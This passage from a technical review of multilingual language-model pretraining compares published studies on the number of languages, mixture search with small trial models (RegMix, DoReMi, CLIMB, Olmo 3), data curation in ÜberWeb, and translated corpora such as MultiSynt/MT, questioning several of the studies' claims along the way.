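A developer who needs only one language can train a new model on it or continue training an existing multilingual one. Longpre and colleagues compared the two approaches using models with 2 billion parameters. Their multilingual model had already trained on a trillion tokens in 420 languages, with each language's share set by UniMax. The further-trained multilingual model was better at first, but the new model overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language.

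The crossover comes later for larger models. Longpre and colleagues estimate that it happens at a training compute of about 1.1 million × N^1.65, where N is the number of parameters. Since training compute is roughly 6ND, where D is the number of training tokens, the crossover comes at about 206 billion tokens for a 2-billion-parameter model and 510 billion for an 8-billion-parameter model. One of their charts gives a constant nine times as large, which would put the crossover for the smaller model at about 1.9 trillion tokens and contradict their measurements.

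Most languages have too little text to justify training from scratch, so starting from a multilingual model is the better choice. Reaching even 144 billion tokens would take 187 passes over the Swahili in MADLAD-400, and 18 passes over the Hindi. Longpre and colleagues' crossover formula doesn't account for repetition, so it probably makes training from scratch look better than it is for such languages. Training from scratch makes sense when a language has at least tens of billions of tokens and the developer can pay for a long run. The comparison also leaves out the compute needed to train the multilingual model, which is fair only if someone else has already published one.

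### Why the EPFL experiments found almost no penalty

Longpre and colleagues found that loss rises steadily with the number of languages. Foroutan and colleagues at EPFL saw almost no change when they went from 25 to 400 languages in their natural proportions, but the two teams compared different things.

ATLAS compares multilingual models with single-language ones, but every model in the EPFL experiment was trained on at least 25 languages besides English. Any harm from the first 25 was therefore present in every EPFL run, so comparing the runs could not reveal it. Under the ATLAS law, the capacity term grows by 42% from one language to 25, and by another 36% from 25 to 400.

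The two studies differed even more in how they divided training among languages. ATLAS gives every language an equal share, so going from 25 to 400 languages at a fixed total would cut each original language's text by 94%. Under the natural shares at EPFL, the added languages, counted as all those beyond the 50 largest, received about 2% of the 60 billion non-English tokens, and English always kept its 40 billion.

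The ATLAS law itself can separate the effect of having less text from the effect of having more languages. The following estimates are for the part of the loss above E, in a model that starts with the best balance of size and data:

| Change | Same total text | Same text per language |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 25 languages | 41% higher | 1% higher |
| From 25 to 400 languages | 35% higher | 1% higher |

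Most of the penalty in ATLAS comes from dividing a fixed amount of text among more languages. When each language keeps the same amount of text, the scaling law predicts that adding languages does almost no harm, much as the EPFL team found for English. These estimates resolve most of the apparent contradiction between the two studies, but they are rough because Longpre and colleagues fitted the law only to equal shares and to at most 50 languages.

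The EPFL runs with temperature sampling are closer to ATLAS because they gave small languages a substantial part of training, and in those runs the loss did rise. Text quality and repetition may add to the penalty in both studies. The 50-language mixture in ATLAS includes Bambara, a language of Mali. MADLAD-400 has so little Bambara text that splitting even 25 billion training tokens equally among the 50 languages would probably repeat it dozens of times. The law for K languages does not discount repeated text, so any harm the repetition does to the other languages is counted in φ and ψ.

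Languages still compete for capacity, at least in small models. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* compares models trained on 12 and 200 languages, with the same number of tokens for each of the original 12. In ordinary models, which use every parameter for every token, adding languages raised the loss in those 12. The increase was 83% smaller in models with 32 experts, which are alternative blocks of parameters. Only one expert processes each token, so these models can store much more with about the same computation per token. All the models compared used fewer than 600 million parameters per token, well below EPFL's 3 billion, which may be another reason the EPFL team saw so little harm.

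## Choosing shares of languages and domains with small trial models: CLIMB and RegMix

A developer who mainly wants a good mixture can search for one directly, without a general law like ATLAS. They train many small models, each on a different mixture, then test them and fit a function that predicts the test results from the shares of languages or domains in the mixture. Domains are kinds of text, such as web pages, code, mathematics, books and reference works. The developer then trains the large model on the mixture with the best predicted result.

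### A search with three sources

Suppose a developer has web text, code and reference works, and wants a model that can answer general questions and write programs. The numbers here are invented. Four small models give these losses:

| Training text | Loss on general questions | Loss on programming |
|---|---|---|
| Only web text | 2.37 | 2.00 |
| Only code | 3.00 | 1.05 |
| Only reference works | 2.14 | 2.00 |
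| A third of each | 2.37 | 1.37 |

If w, c and r are the shares of web text, code and reference works, two simple functions fit all four results:

$$L_{\text{questions}} = 2 + e^{-(w+2r)}, \qquad L_{\text{programming}} = 1 + e^{-3c}.$$

With these curved functions, the predicted average loss is lowest for a mixture of 52% reference works, 48% code and no web text. If the functions were straight lines, the lowest predicted loss would always come from using only one source.

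But reference works are scarce. If the developer has 25 billion tokens of them, a training budget of 1,000 billion tokens and a limit of four passes over the same text, their share can be at most 10%. The best mixture is then 35% web text, 55% code and 10% reference works. If general questions count three times as much as programming, the best mixture becomes 62.5% web text, 27.5% code and 10% reference works. Real searches involve many more sources, and the trial results are noisy, so no function fits them exactly.

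### DoReMi and RegMix

*DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023), an influential early method, used a single trial model of 280 million parameters and changed its data mixture during training. The method gave more weight to domains where the trial model's loss was furthest above that of an already trained reference model. The average shares over the run became the mixture for a model with 8 billion parameters. DoReMi uses the gap between the two losses because some text is hard for any model to predict, so a high loss alone doesn't mean that more training would help.

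The large model scored 6.5 points higher than one trained on the default shares of the Pile, an English collection, and matched that model's accuracy in 2.6 times fewer steps. DoReMi set the shares without using any benchmark.

*RegMix* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) instead trained 512 tiny models, each with about a million parameters, on a billion tokens each, using different mixtures of 17 domains from the Pile. A regression model built from decision trees then used the 17 shares in each mixture to predict the loss on web text. The final mixture was the average of the 100 mixtures with the lowest predicted loss. The trials together took about 2% of the compute needed to train one 1-billion-parameter model.

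To test the predictions, Liu and colleagues trained 64 models with 1 billion parameters each on new mixtures. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.97. A model trained on RegMix's own mixture averaged 47.3 on 14 benchmarks, compared with 45.1 for the Pile's hand-picked shares and 46.8 for DoReMi's. The comparison is slightly unfair to DoReMi, because its shares were designed for the full Pile and had to be rescaled to 17 domains.

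Training on the Pile's web text alone also gave 46.8, so using more web text was enough to get most of the gain over the hand-picked shares. Loss on web text predicted benchmark scores better than loss on Wikipedia, which developers had often given extra weight because of its quality.

### How Olmo 3's developers chose their mixture

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a full mixture search for the Allen Institute for AI's open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The training text is almost entirely English, so the search covered domains, topics and programming languages. The team trained about five trial models per domain, each with 30 million parameters and 3 billion training tokens. They fitted a separate function to predict each test's result from the mixture, then chose the mixture with the best predicted average among those within their cap on repeated data.

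| Source | Share of available text (%) | Share of training (%) | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 87.4 | 76.1 | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 10.4 | 13.6 | 0.83 |
| Code | 1.5 | 6.9 | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.4 | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| arXiv papers | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.7 |

The share of code rose almost fivefold and the share of mathematical pages sevenfold, while Wikipedia got no extra weight. Wikibooks is the only separate category for books, so the mixture doesn't show how much text from books a developer should use. The figure for web pages is an average of very different weights, because the team repeated the best pages up to seven times and dropped the worst.

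Within web text, the search strongly favoured science and software topics. The team tested the resulting mix on models with 1 billion parameters, measuring loss on the correct answers in bits per byte. Loss was 0.056 lower on average than with natural shares, and up to 0.209 lower on a single test. It was higher on 13 of 54 tests, but never by more than 0.035.

In the experiments behind *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026), rankings from trial models with 30 million parameters had a correlation of about 0.90 with rankings from models with 1 billion, but the correlation was only 0.73 for trial models with 1 million. This seems to contradict RegMix, which used "1M" trial models, but its published code suggests that those models had closer to 15 million parameters.

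They also found that the mixture with the lowest predicted loss was not the best one to train on. Results improved when they penalized mixtures far from the natural shares. This is probably because a search over many mixtures tends to pick one whose predicted loss is too low, and such errors are more likely far from the mixtures covered by the trials.

Data sources keep changing while a model is in development, and repeating the search after each change takes many trial runs. Chen and colleagues therefore fix the proportions among the unchanged sources and treat them as one source. For example, if three sources have shares of 25%, 25% and 50%, and a search gives a new source 60%, the old ones get 10%, 10% and 20%. Over five updates ending with 64 domains, this took 216 trial runs, compared with 832 for repeating the whole search each time. It lowered the average loss by 11.6% relative to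 natural shares, while the repeated full search lowered it by 12.2%.

The shortcut works less well if the new source affects the same tests as an existing one, as with GitHub code and web pages about software. A developer adding Ukrainian to a mixture with a lot of Russian might therefore want to choose both shares again.

### CLIMB: counting the help from other languages

In *Exploring Polyglot Harmony*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2025) use trial models to choose each language's share of the training data. They call their method CLIMB (Cross-Lingual Interaction-aware Multilingual Balancing). Nvidia has an unrelated method, also called CLIMB, that groups text by meaning and searches for the best shares of those groups. Olmo 3's developers drew on Nvidia's method.

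CLIMB starts by measuring how much text a language effectively has. Suppose a model trains on 100 billion tokens, of which 10% are Arabic, and predicts Arabic as well as an Arabic-only model trained on 15.7 billion. Arabic's actual share is 0.1, but its interaction-aware ratio is 0.157. The difference is the help from the other languages, and it would be negative if they did harm. For language i with share r, the ratio is

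$$\tilde r_i = r_i + \Big(\sum_{j\neq i}\alpha_{j\to i}\,r_j\Big)\left(1-e^{-\eta_i r_i}\right).$$

Here α is how strongly language j helps language i, and this strength depends on the total number of training tokens. The last factor is zero if a language has no text of its own and approaches one as the language's share grows, at a rate set by η. The Arabic example corresponds to an α of 0.1 for every other language and an η of 10.

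CLIMB then chooses the shares in two steps:

1. It calculates the ideal proportions between the languages' interaction-aware ratios. At these proportions, a little more effective text would lower the weighted total loss equally in every language.
2. It searches for actual shares that come close to those proportions while making the sum of the interaction-aware ratios as large as possible. This favours mixtures in which languages help each other.

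The two steps give only approximately the same answer as minimising the total loss directly, although Guo and colleagues argue that the answers are the same. The first step treats effective text as freely movable between languages, but adding Spanish tokens may also raise the ratios of Portuguese and Italian.

The trials take a lot of compute. Each language needs runs at three different shares and two training lengths, so 16 languages require 96 runs, each with a 1.2-billion-parameter model. At the stated average of ten hours on 64 GPUs per run, the total is about 61,000 GPU-hours.

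The trials for each language also divide the remaining text equally among the others. If the fit uses only that language's loss, as in the published algorithm, the runs show how much the other languages help in total but can't separate their individual effects.

The function still predicted losses well. Extrapolating from runs of up to 100 billion tokens to a trillion, with 16 languages, gave an R² of 0.94, compared with 0.83 for the law by He and colleagues that treats language families as independent. The team then trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens in Arabic, Chinese, Dutch, English, French, German, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Thai, Turkish and Vietnamese. The averages below cover all 14 benchmarks.

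| How the shares were set | Average score |
|---|---|
| CLIMB | 45.3 |
| Equal shares | 44.0 |
| Separate scaling law for each language, without transfer | 43.4 |
| Natural shares | 43.1 |
| Law by He and colleagues | 43.1 |

CLIMB beat equal shares on 13 of the 14 benchmarks, but its average lead was only 1.3 points, and the paper gives no margins of error. One of the benchmarks covers 11 languages, five of which were not in the training mixture. The same shares also gave the best results in a 7-billion-parameter model, by 3.4% on average. All 16 languages have plenty of web text, and the formula has no term for repetition, so these results are little help in setting a share for Yoruba.

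### Whether the best small mixture is still best at full size

Several studies support using small models to choose mixtures. *Domain2Vec* (2025) reports that the ranking of mixtures barely changed between models of 83 million and 1.6 billion parameters, though it mixed only two datasets and varied their shares in steps of 20%. In *MergeMix* (2026), a mixture chosen with an 8-billion-parameter model beat a hand-tuned one in a later training stage of a 16-billion-parameter model. This result is encouraging for large models, but the larger model was only twice the size of the smaller one.

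Other studies found that the best mixture changes with model size and length of training. According to *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026), larger models do best with more text rich in factual knowledge and less mathematics and code. In *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026), the target was a model with 700 million parameters trained on 16 billion tokens. A mixture adjusted for that target worked better than the one that was best for 200 million parameters and 8 billion tokens. Guo and colleagues found that the best language shares also shift as training gets longer.

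These findings are compatible because the rankings from small and large models can be similar overall but still differ on which of several good mixtures is best. A mixture with almost no web text is probably bad at any model size, so including such mixtures makes the rankings more similar. Small trials are reliable for ruling out bad mixtures, but a slightly better result with 12% Spanish than with 10% is only weak evidence that 12% is better for a large model.

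Limited supply causes much larger errors, because short trials repeat scarce text fewer times than the full run does. *Repetition Mismatch* tests a remedy that shrinks every source by the same factor as the training run. Suppose the full run has 1,000 billion tokens, 1% of them Swahili, and the developer has 2 billion tokens of Swahili. The full run passes over that text five times. A trial one sixteenth as long also makes five passes if the developer limits it to 125 million of the Swahili tokens.

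The experiments mixed 117 million tokens of selected Wikipedia articles with ordinary web text. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, a single set of short trials missed the best web share by 85 percentage points without the correction and by 10 with it. For the smallest model, with 30 million parameters, the correction increased the error from 25 points to 55.

Extrapolating from trials of two different lengths worked about as well for the 1.17-billion-parameter model, with an error of 9 points, but each candidate mixture used 19% of the full token budget. The trial and final models were the same size in all these tests, so matching the repetition doesn't remove errors caused by a change in model size.

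### Choosing what to optimise

The developer must decide what counts as the best mixture before searching for it. In CLIMB, the developer gives each language an importance weight, based for example on its number of speakers or customers. The developer could also aim for the best possible performance in the worst-served language. *PiKE* (2025) describes an objective that can be adjusted between minimizing the average loss and minimizing the worst loss.

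The choice of target languages can change the recommended shares even for languages outside the target. *GRAPE* (2025) applied RegMix to Wikipedia text to improve performance in Catalan, Danish, Romanian and Ukrainian, and RegMix raised the shares of German and Spanish. Adding Dutch, Polish, Portuguese and Turkish as targets greatly raised the share of Russian and further cut that of English. *Olmo 3* reports a similar effect for domains, where the recommended mixture changed when the team gave more emphasis to question answering, mathematics or coding.

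Trial runs can show how much raising one language's share worsens the model's performance in another. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a model built mainly for Tamil, compares Tamil-English mixtures using models with 153 million parameters. Raising the Tamil share from 50% to 65% lowered the Tamil loss by 0.042 and raised the English loss by 0.085. Raising it from 65% to 80% lowered the Tamil loss by another 0.036 and raised the English loss by another 0.152.

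If losses in Tamil and English are weighted equally, 50% is the best of these three shares. A developer would choose 65% only if a given change in loss mattered at least twice as much in Tamil as in English, and 80% only if it mattered more than four times as much. The right weight for Tamil depends on who the model is for, so further trials can't determine it.

Developers often set the share of each language before they run any trials. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes trials on 100 billion tokens that compared German web pages, PDFs, news and synthetic text. Every candidate mixture was roughly 90% to 93% English, so the trials could help developers decide which German text to use, but not whether to use much more of it.

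## ÜberWeb: improving data quality instead of raising a language's share

Mixture searches and scaling laws help a developer divide training between languages, but they don't improve the text. DatologyAI, a company that prepares training data for model developers, argues that better text can provide much of the benefit of giving a language a larger share. Carranza, Mentzer, Monti and colleagues (2026) describe the company's multilingual project, ÜberWeb, in *Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset*. They argue that much of the apparent competition between languages comes from poor data, not limited model capacity.

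ÜberWeb filters documents with trained models, selects documents using vectors that represent their meaning, and has a language model rephrase good documents. The models for these steps were chosen or trained separately for each language. The company behind ÜberWeb sells this curation as a service and has not published the full recipe, so outsiders can't reproduce it.

### English paired with 13 languages

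For the controlled experiments, the team trained 3-billion-parameter models on 60 billion tokens each, half in English and half in one other language. The other languages were Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese. For each language pair, the team trained one model on uncurated text, one on curated English with uncurated text in the other language, and one on curated text in both. They tested the models on versions of MMLU and ARC Challenge in each language, and on Belebele, a reading test with the same passages in every language.

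| Comparison | Language tested | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|
| Curated English instead of uncurated | The other language | 3.9% on average, with gains in 12 of 13 languages |
| Curated text in both languages instead of neither | The other language | 16.9% |
| Curated text in the other language, with English curated in both cases | English | 1.2% on average, with gains in 12 of 13 pairs |

For a model that scores 40%, these gains would be 1.6, 6.7 and 0.5 points. The abstract gives the 16.9% as a maximum, but the main text compares it with the 3.9% as if both were averages. Either way, curating a language's own text improved scores in that language far more than curating English text did.

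The gain in English is tiny, and Carranza and colleagues give no margins of error. But if the other language's text made no difference, English would improve by chance in at least 12 of 13 pairs less than once in 500 tries. *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models*, an independent study by Seto, ter Hoeve and colleagues at Apple (2025), partly supports the finding. They trained English-French models and improved only the French half of the data, by keeping the best tenth of a web corpus. With French from FineWeb2, the English score on six reasoning tests rose from 60.3 to 61.1, a relative gain of 1.3%. With French from RedPajama 2, it stayed at 59.7.

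Carranza and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the word "uncurated" is misleading. Their English baseline data came from DCLM, which had already passed a strict quality classifier, and the data for other languages came from FineWeb2, which had passed only rule-based filters. Filtered text is harder to improve on, which makes the results more impressive. The English text also started out cleaner, which may be one reason curating it helped less.

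Improving the English data helped most in languages similar to English. The gain averaged 8.6% in Spanish, French and German, and 3.9% in Hindi and Arabic. Gains tended to be smaller the farther a language was from English, as measured by three embedding models (correlation −0.62), and the worse an English-only model predicted it (−0.70). With only 13 languages, the true value of the first correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.1 to −0.9.

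Similarity to English can't be the whole explanation. If the published figures are simple averages, the remaining eight languages gained only about 2.2% on average, less than Hindi and Arabic, even though they include Portuguese, which is closer to English. Bengali was the only language that did not gain. A model that handles Bengali very poorly is unlikely to score higher on a Bengali test because of what it learned from English.

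### A trillion tokens with a small multilingual share

Carranza and colleagues then built a general corpus of 20 trillion tokens, which also covers code, science and reasoning. They trained models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on a random trillion of these tokens and raised the multilingual share in three phases:

| Phase | Training tokens (billion) | Multilingual share | Multilingual tokens (billion) |
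|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 650 | 5% | 32.5 |
| 2 | 250 | 10% | 25.0 |
| 3 | 100 | 20% | 20.0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 7.75% | 77.5 |

That averages about 6 billion tokens for each of the 13 languages, a fifth of what each language had in the bilingual experiments. Carranza and colleagues claim that the resulting models match strong public ones with 4 to 10 times less training compute. DatologyAI advertises only the tenfold figure on its website.

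The tenfold saving comes from comparing the 3-billion-parameter model with LFM2.5, a 1.2-billion-parameter model that Liquid AI trained on 28 trillion tokens. LFM2.5 scores at about the level of guessing in Vietnamese, Indonesian and Hindi, which lowers its average. Training a small model for so long also uses training compute inefficiently, which developers accept because the finished model takes little compute to run. With the constants that Longpre and colleagues fitted for English, the two models would reach almost the same loss, about 0.78 and 0.77, if they trained on the same data. So the difference in model size could account for the tenfold saving even if curation contributed nothing.

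Comparing models of the same size is fairer. The scores below are averages of the published results, with all 13 languages weighted equally.

| Model | Parameters (billion) | Training compute (10²² operations) | Average score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DatologyAI 3B | 3 | 1.8 | 51.8 |
| Llama 3.2 (Meta) | 3 | 16 | 47.1 |
| SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | 3 | 19 | 52.1 |
| Granite 4.0 (IBM) | 3 | 27 | 59.3 |
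| DatologyAI 8B | 8 | 4.8 | 62.3 |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 8 | 72 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | 8 | 170 | 77.7 |

The smaller DatologyAI model beat Llama 3.2 with a ninth of the compute and roughly matched SmolLM3 with about a tenth. The larger one beat Llama 3.1 with a fifteenth. These are big reductions in compute, even though the other developers were not all aiming at these 13 languages. Carranza and colleagues write that SmolLM3 and Granite used ten times as much compute as their 8-billion-parameter model, but by their own figures SmolLM3 used about 4 times as much and Granite about 6.

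The estimates leave out the compute for curation. According to DatologyAI, language models generated more than 8 trillion of the corpus's 20 trillion tokens, on up to 2,048 GPUs at a time. The size of those models isn't public, but if each had 8 billion parameters, generating the 400 billion synthetic tokens in a one-trillion-token sample would add about 36% to the training compute of the smaller model and 13% to that of the larger, which would reduce the saving but not eliminate it.

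Arcee AI used the same corpus for Trinity Large, a model with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for each token. The model was trained on 17 trillion tokens, with 14 target languages (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026, *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*). About 8% of the tokens were multilingual, which gave each language nearly 100 billion, so Trinity isn't evidence that 6 billion is enough. The technical report has no multilingual test results. Carranza and colleagues publish scores for Trinity that average 83.5%, compared with 77.7% for Qwen3. Trinity used somewhat less compute than Qwen3, but it has 50 times as many parameters in total.

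Sirovatka and colleagues also report that the full corpus contains about 1 trillion synthetic multilingual tokens. If the multilingual share is about 8%, roughly 60% of the multilingual text is synthetic. The better data is therefore largely text that other models have rewritten, and some of the gain may come from knowledge encoded in those models.

The rewriting includes turning web pages into questions and answers, and all three benchmarks use multiple-choice questions. The MMLU and ARC questions were first written in English, and Belebele's passages are parallel translations, so knowledge from English text is unusually useful on all three.

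Hindi and Bengali offer the clearest test of whether better text can replace a larger share. Sarvam-1, an Indian model with 2 billion parameters, used as much training compute as the larger DatologyAI model but trained on roughly 200 billion Hindi and 100 billion Bengali tokens. It averaged 53% in Hindi and 51% in Bengali, while the DatologyAI model averaged 49% and 45%, and it scored higher on all six tests. Carranza and colleagues write that their models can match or beat such specialised models, but they did not in these two languages. In Korean, the DatologyAI model narrowly beat the specialised Tri-7B with half the compute. A developer who mainly cares about Hindi should still give it a large share, though the model will then do somewhat worse in other languages.

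### Poor data or limited capacity

These results are good evidence that better text improves multilingual models, but much weaker evidence that poor text causes the interference between languages. Better text improves single-language models too, so scores would rise even if limited capacity caused all the interference. Carranza and colleagues report no test scores for single-language models, and their controlled experiments used one model size and two languages at a time.

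A direct test would measure the multilingual penalty, meaning how much worse a model does in a language than a single-language model that saw the same text in it. The two explanations make different predictions about this penalty:

| Change | If poor data causes the penalty | If limited capacity causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good text in every language, same model size | It nearly disappears | It remains |
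| A larger model, same text | It remains | It shrinks |
| More languages, all with good text | It hardly changes | It grows |

Seto and colleagues come closest to testing the first prediction. Their 1.3-billion-parameter bilingual model, trained on English and French text from mC4, scored 53.5 on the English reasoning tests, while an English-only model scored 56.3. They then machine-translated English corpora into French to give both languages text of similar quality. A bilingual model trained on good text in both languages was 2% to 2.5% behind the best English-only model after 31 billion tokens, and within 1% of it after about 210 billion.

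This result supports the quality explanation, but the amount of text also matters. At each point, the bilingual model had been trained on only half as much English, which hurts most early in training. A capacity limit should hurt more as training continues and the model has more to store, but here the gap closed.

However, learning two languages takes little of the capacity of a model this size. Under the ATLAS law, going from one language to two raises the capacity term by only 8%, which is probably too little for these tests to detect. The experiments with 13 language pairs have the same weakness, because each combines English with only one other language and the dispute is mainly about models that have to learn dozens.

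The best evidence for the capacity explanation comes from very small models. In *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models*, 86-million-parameter models that read text as images got worse at their original four languages (English, Hindi, Chinese and Ukrainian) when the number of languages rose to 16, even though no text in those four was removed. Noisy text is an unlikely cause, because the team added only languages with plenty of text, from the same corpus. Adding languages in a familiar script did about as much harm as adding languages in new scripts.

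A model with 307 million parameters made up for this loss, which fits the capacity explanation. But a model of that size would probably have done better with four languages too. The team did not train a four-language model of that size, so we can't tell how much of the penalty remained.

Small models may run out of capacity partly because they fail to share what they learn between languages. Bafna and colleagues proved that representing more languages needs little extra capacity in principle, but training may not find such an efficient solution. In *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026), models with 87 million parameters trained on English and Chinese Wikipedia did only slightly better than models designed to keep the two languages separate, and they needed more training than an English-only model to reach the same English loss. The researchers lacked the compute to check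 whether larger models share more.

Carranza and colleagues also cite the EPFL experiments in support of their thesis, quoting the remark that the problem "resembles a curse of data quality". In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, that remark applies only to temperature sampling. The same passage uses the term "curse of capacity" for natural shares.

Both explanations can be true. For models with several billion parameters and about a dozen large languages, the quality and amount of text probably matter more than capacity. Capacity is more likely to be a problem in small models, or in models trained on hundreds of languages that each get a substantial share of the data.

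ÜberWeb offers no evidence about the smallest languages. Even Bengali, which has the fewest documents of the 13 languages, has 15 million in FineWeb2. The method also needs models that can judge and rephrase text in each language, and no such models exist for most small languages.

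## Training on translated text: MultiSynt/MT

Machine translation systems cover far more languages than the models that can judge or rephrase text well. Meta's open NLLB-200 system, for example, covers 200 languages. A developer who lacks good text in Maltese or Welsh can therefore translate English pages, which are plentiful even after strict filtering. HPLT 3.0, a large open collection of native web text, has only about 1 billion tokens of Maltese, and a quality classifier that kept the best tenth would leave about 100 million.

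Translated text has two weaknesses. Its wording tends to follow the English original, a pattern linguists call translationese, and its subject matter still comes from the English-speaking web.

### 155 million English pages in 36 languages

*MultiSynt/MT* (2026), by Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues, describes an open corpus of about 4.8 trillion translated tokens. The team, supported by the OpenEuroLLM project, randomly sampled 155 million documents (about 100 billion English tokens) from the part of Nvidia's Nemotron-CC that quality classifiers had rated highest. They translated the sample into 36 languages, nearly all of them European.

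MultiSynt/MT uses two kinds of translation system. The small ones, OPUS-MT and HPLT-MT, have 75 to 230 million parameters and cover all 36 languages. They translate short segments separately, which causes errors that a longer context would prevent. For example, English "it" can become "er", "sie" or "es" in German, depending on the gender of a noun that may be several sentences back. The pipeline joins segments shorter than 256 characters and splits sentences longer than 1,024, because these systems run more efficiently on inputs of similar length.

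The larger systems are two Tower+ models, which are language models adapted for translation. They process longer passages, but the 9-billion-parameter model covers only 16 of the languages and the 72-billion-parameter model only 5. Native speakers rated the larger Tower+ model highest in all seven languages of a blind comparison of six systems, though each language had only one rater and ten documents.

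Tower+ used 3.1 million GPU-hours and about 1.4 gigawatt-hours of electricity for 2.3 trillion tokens. The small systems used roughly 30 to 70 times less energy per token, based on Idahl and colleagues' energy figures for each batch.

| Language | Native text in HPLT 3.0 (billion tokens) | Translated text (billion tokens) | Translated relative to native |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maltese | 1.0 | 178.4 | 182 |
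| Irish | 1.1 | 167.0 | 153 |
| Icelandic | 6.1 | 152.1 | 25 |
| Danish | 62.7 | 122.0 | 1.9 |
| Swedish | 111.8 | 118.6 | 1.1 |
| German | 609.3 | 112.1 | 0.2 |
| Spanish | 659.0 | 104.3 | 0.2 |

The Maltese and Spanish texts are translations of the same English sample, so most of the difference between 178 and 104 billion tokens must come from how the tokenizer splits each language. Because all the translations share this source, the 4.8 trillion tokens contain far less information than the same number of tokens of distinct text would. A model trained on all 36 languages would process the content of each document 36 times. Kazdan and colleagues found that translations act increasingly like duplicates as models improve, so this repetition could become a problem for a large multilingual model. It doesn't matter to a developer who uses the corpus for one or two languages.

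### The comparison with native text

To test the corpus, Idahl and colleagues trained models with 2.15 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, some on translated text and some on native text from HPLT 2.0. The main comparison uses text translated by the small translation systems and averages benchmark scores over Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish. The models trained on translations reached the native models' final score after about 28 billion tokens. At 100 billion tokens, they scored about 15% higher than the native models.

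This large gain doesn't show that translation itself helps. The translated text came from the best-rated pages of the English web, while HPLT 2.0 was not filtered as strictly. Idahl and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the English source could explain the whole difference.

Earlier results make this explanation quite plausible. Messmer and colleagues filtered native Chinese, French and German text with a quality classifier, which cut the training tokens needed to match unfiltered text by about 83%. That reduction is larger than the 72% from translated text. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the baselines and tests differ, but they suggest that a developer working in German should try filtering German text before translating English. In Danish, strict filtering would leave only a few billion tokens of native text, so translation has a clearer advantage.

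Idahl and colleagues trained each model once, so their results don't show how much the scores would vary between runs. The lead is large and steady enough that chance is unlikely to explain all of it. They also tested none of the languages that gain the most text, which is a bigger gap in the evidence. Maltese and Irish translations are probably also worse than Danish ones, because translation systems have had less text in those languages to learn from.

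The benchmarks may also have favoured the translated text. Many of them are translations from English. Idahl and colleagues represented test questions and training documents as vectors that encode their meaning, then found the 20 documents nearest to each question. For the science questions in ARC Challenge, 82% of these documents came from the translated corpus, compared with the 50% expected if both corpora covered the questions equally. For HellaSwag, which is about everyday situations, the figure was 53%.

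Leaked test questions don't seem to be the reason. A search for word sequences shared with the tests flagged about 35,000 of the 155 million English documents, or 0.02%. The team trained two models with 0.6 billion parameters on the English text, one with those documents and one without, and both models' scores rose at a similar pace throughout training.

### Norwegian idioms and quiz questions

Idahl and colleagues used NorEval, a collection of Norwegian datasets, to test models on material that did not originate in English. They compared two models trained on native Norwegian text (HPLT 2.0 and 3.0) with two trained on translations (from the smaller Tower+ model and from OPUS-MT).

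One task is to complete Norwegian idioms, which a translator has little reason to use when translating English pages. A Norwegian might write that a strong-willed person "har bein i nesa" (literally "has bones in the nose"), but a translation of "she is strong-willed" will normally use the plain adjective. Another task uses quiz questions from NRK, the public broadcaster, many of them about Norway. The native models led on both tasks throughout training, in both written standards of Norwegian. They also had the higher average score across all 33 task configurations.

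Later in training, the models trained on translated text scored higher on Norwegian versions of two English tests, one of common sense and one of elementary science. So the ranking depends largely on where the questions come from. For a developer whose users are Norwegian, the NorEval average is probably a better guide than the 15% gain on the standard tests. Idahl and colleagues ran this comparison only in Norwegian, but they cite earlier studies of Arabic, Indonesian and Tamil that also found linguistic or cultural gaps in models trained on translations.

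### Differences in fluency that multiple-choice tests miss

Idahl and colleagues trained a model on each system's translations for Swedish only. The three models scored almost the same on standard benchmarks, although people had rated the systems' translations very differently. Most of these benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, which don't penalize a model for writing clumsy Swedish.

The team therefore had models continue 100 sentence openings in each of five languages. Another language model, DeepSeek V3.1, compared each continuation with one from a model trained on native text. This time the models' ranking matched the human ratings of the translations, with both Tower+ versions ahead of OPUS-MT. All three did at least as well as the model trained on native text.

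In a blind comparison with 482 judgments across six languages, people more often preferred the native model in Swedish, Finnish, Dutch, Danish and Spanish, and the model trained on translated text only in Norwegian Bokmål. This is weak evidence, because about half of the judgments were for Swedish and only 20 were for Spanish. Still, it contradicts DeepSeek's verdict, and I would trust Swedish readers over a language model to judge whether a text sounds Swedish.

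Developers use multiple-choice scores to decide how much translated text to include. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) reports that training on question-and-answer pairs translated from English led to higher scores on Global-MMLU, a multilingual version of MMLU, than training on several other sources of multilingual text, including native web pages. Nvidia then gave these pairs a much higher weight in its mixture. The pairs may well be useful, but this test suits them unusually well, because its questions have a similar format and were also translated from English.

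### Choosing which English pages to translate

The ÜberWeb team separately varied the quality of the English text being translated, which was not possible in the MultiSynt/MT comparison. *Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset* describes 3-billion-parameter models trained on 60 billion tokens of English and either Hindi, Bengali or Arabic. The English half stayed the same, while the other half was FineWeb2 text alone, FineWeb2 with translations of random English pages, or FineWeb2 with translations of English pages that a quality classifier scored highly.

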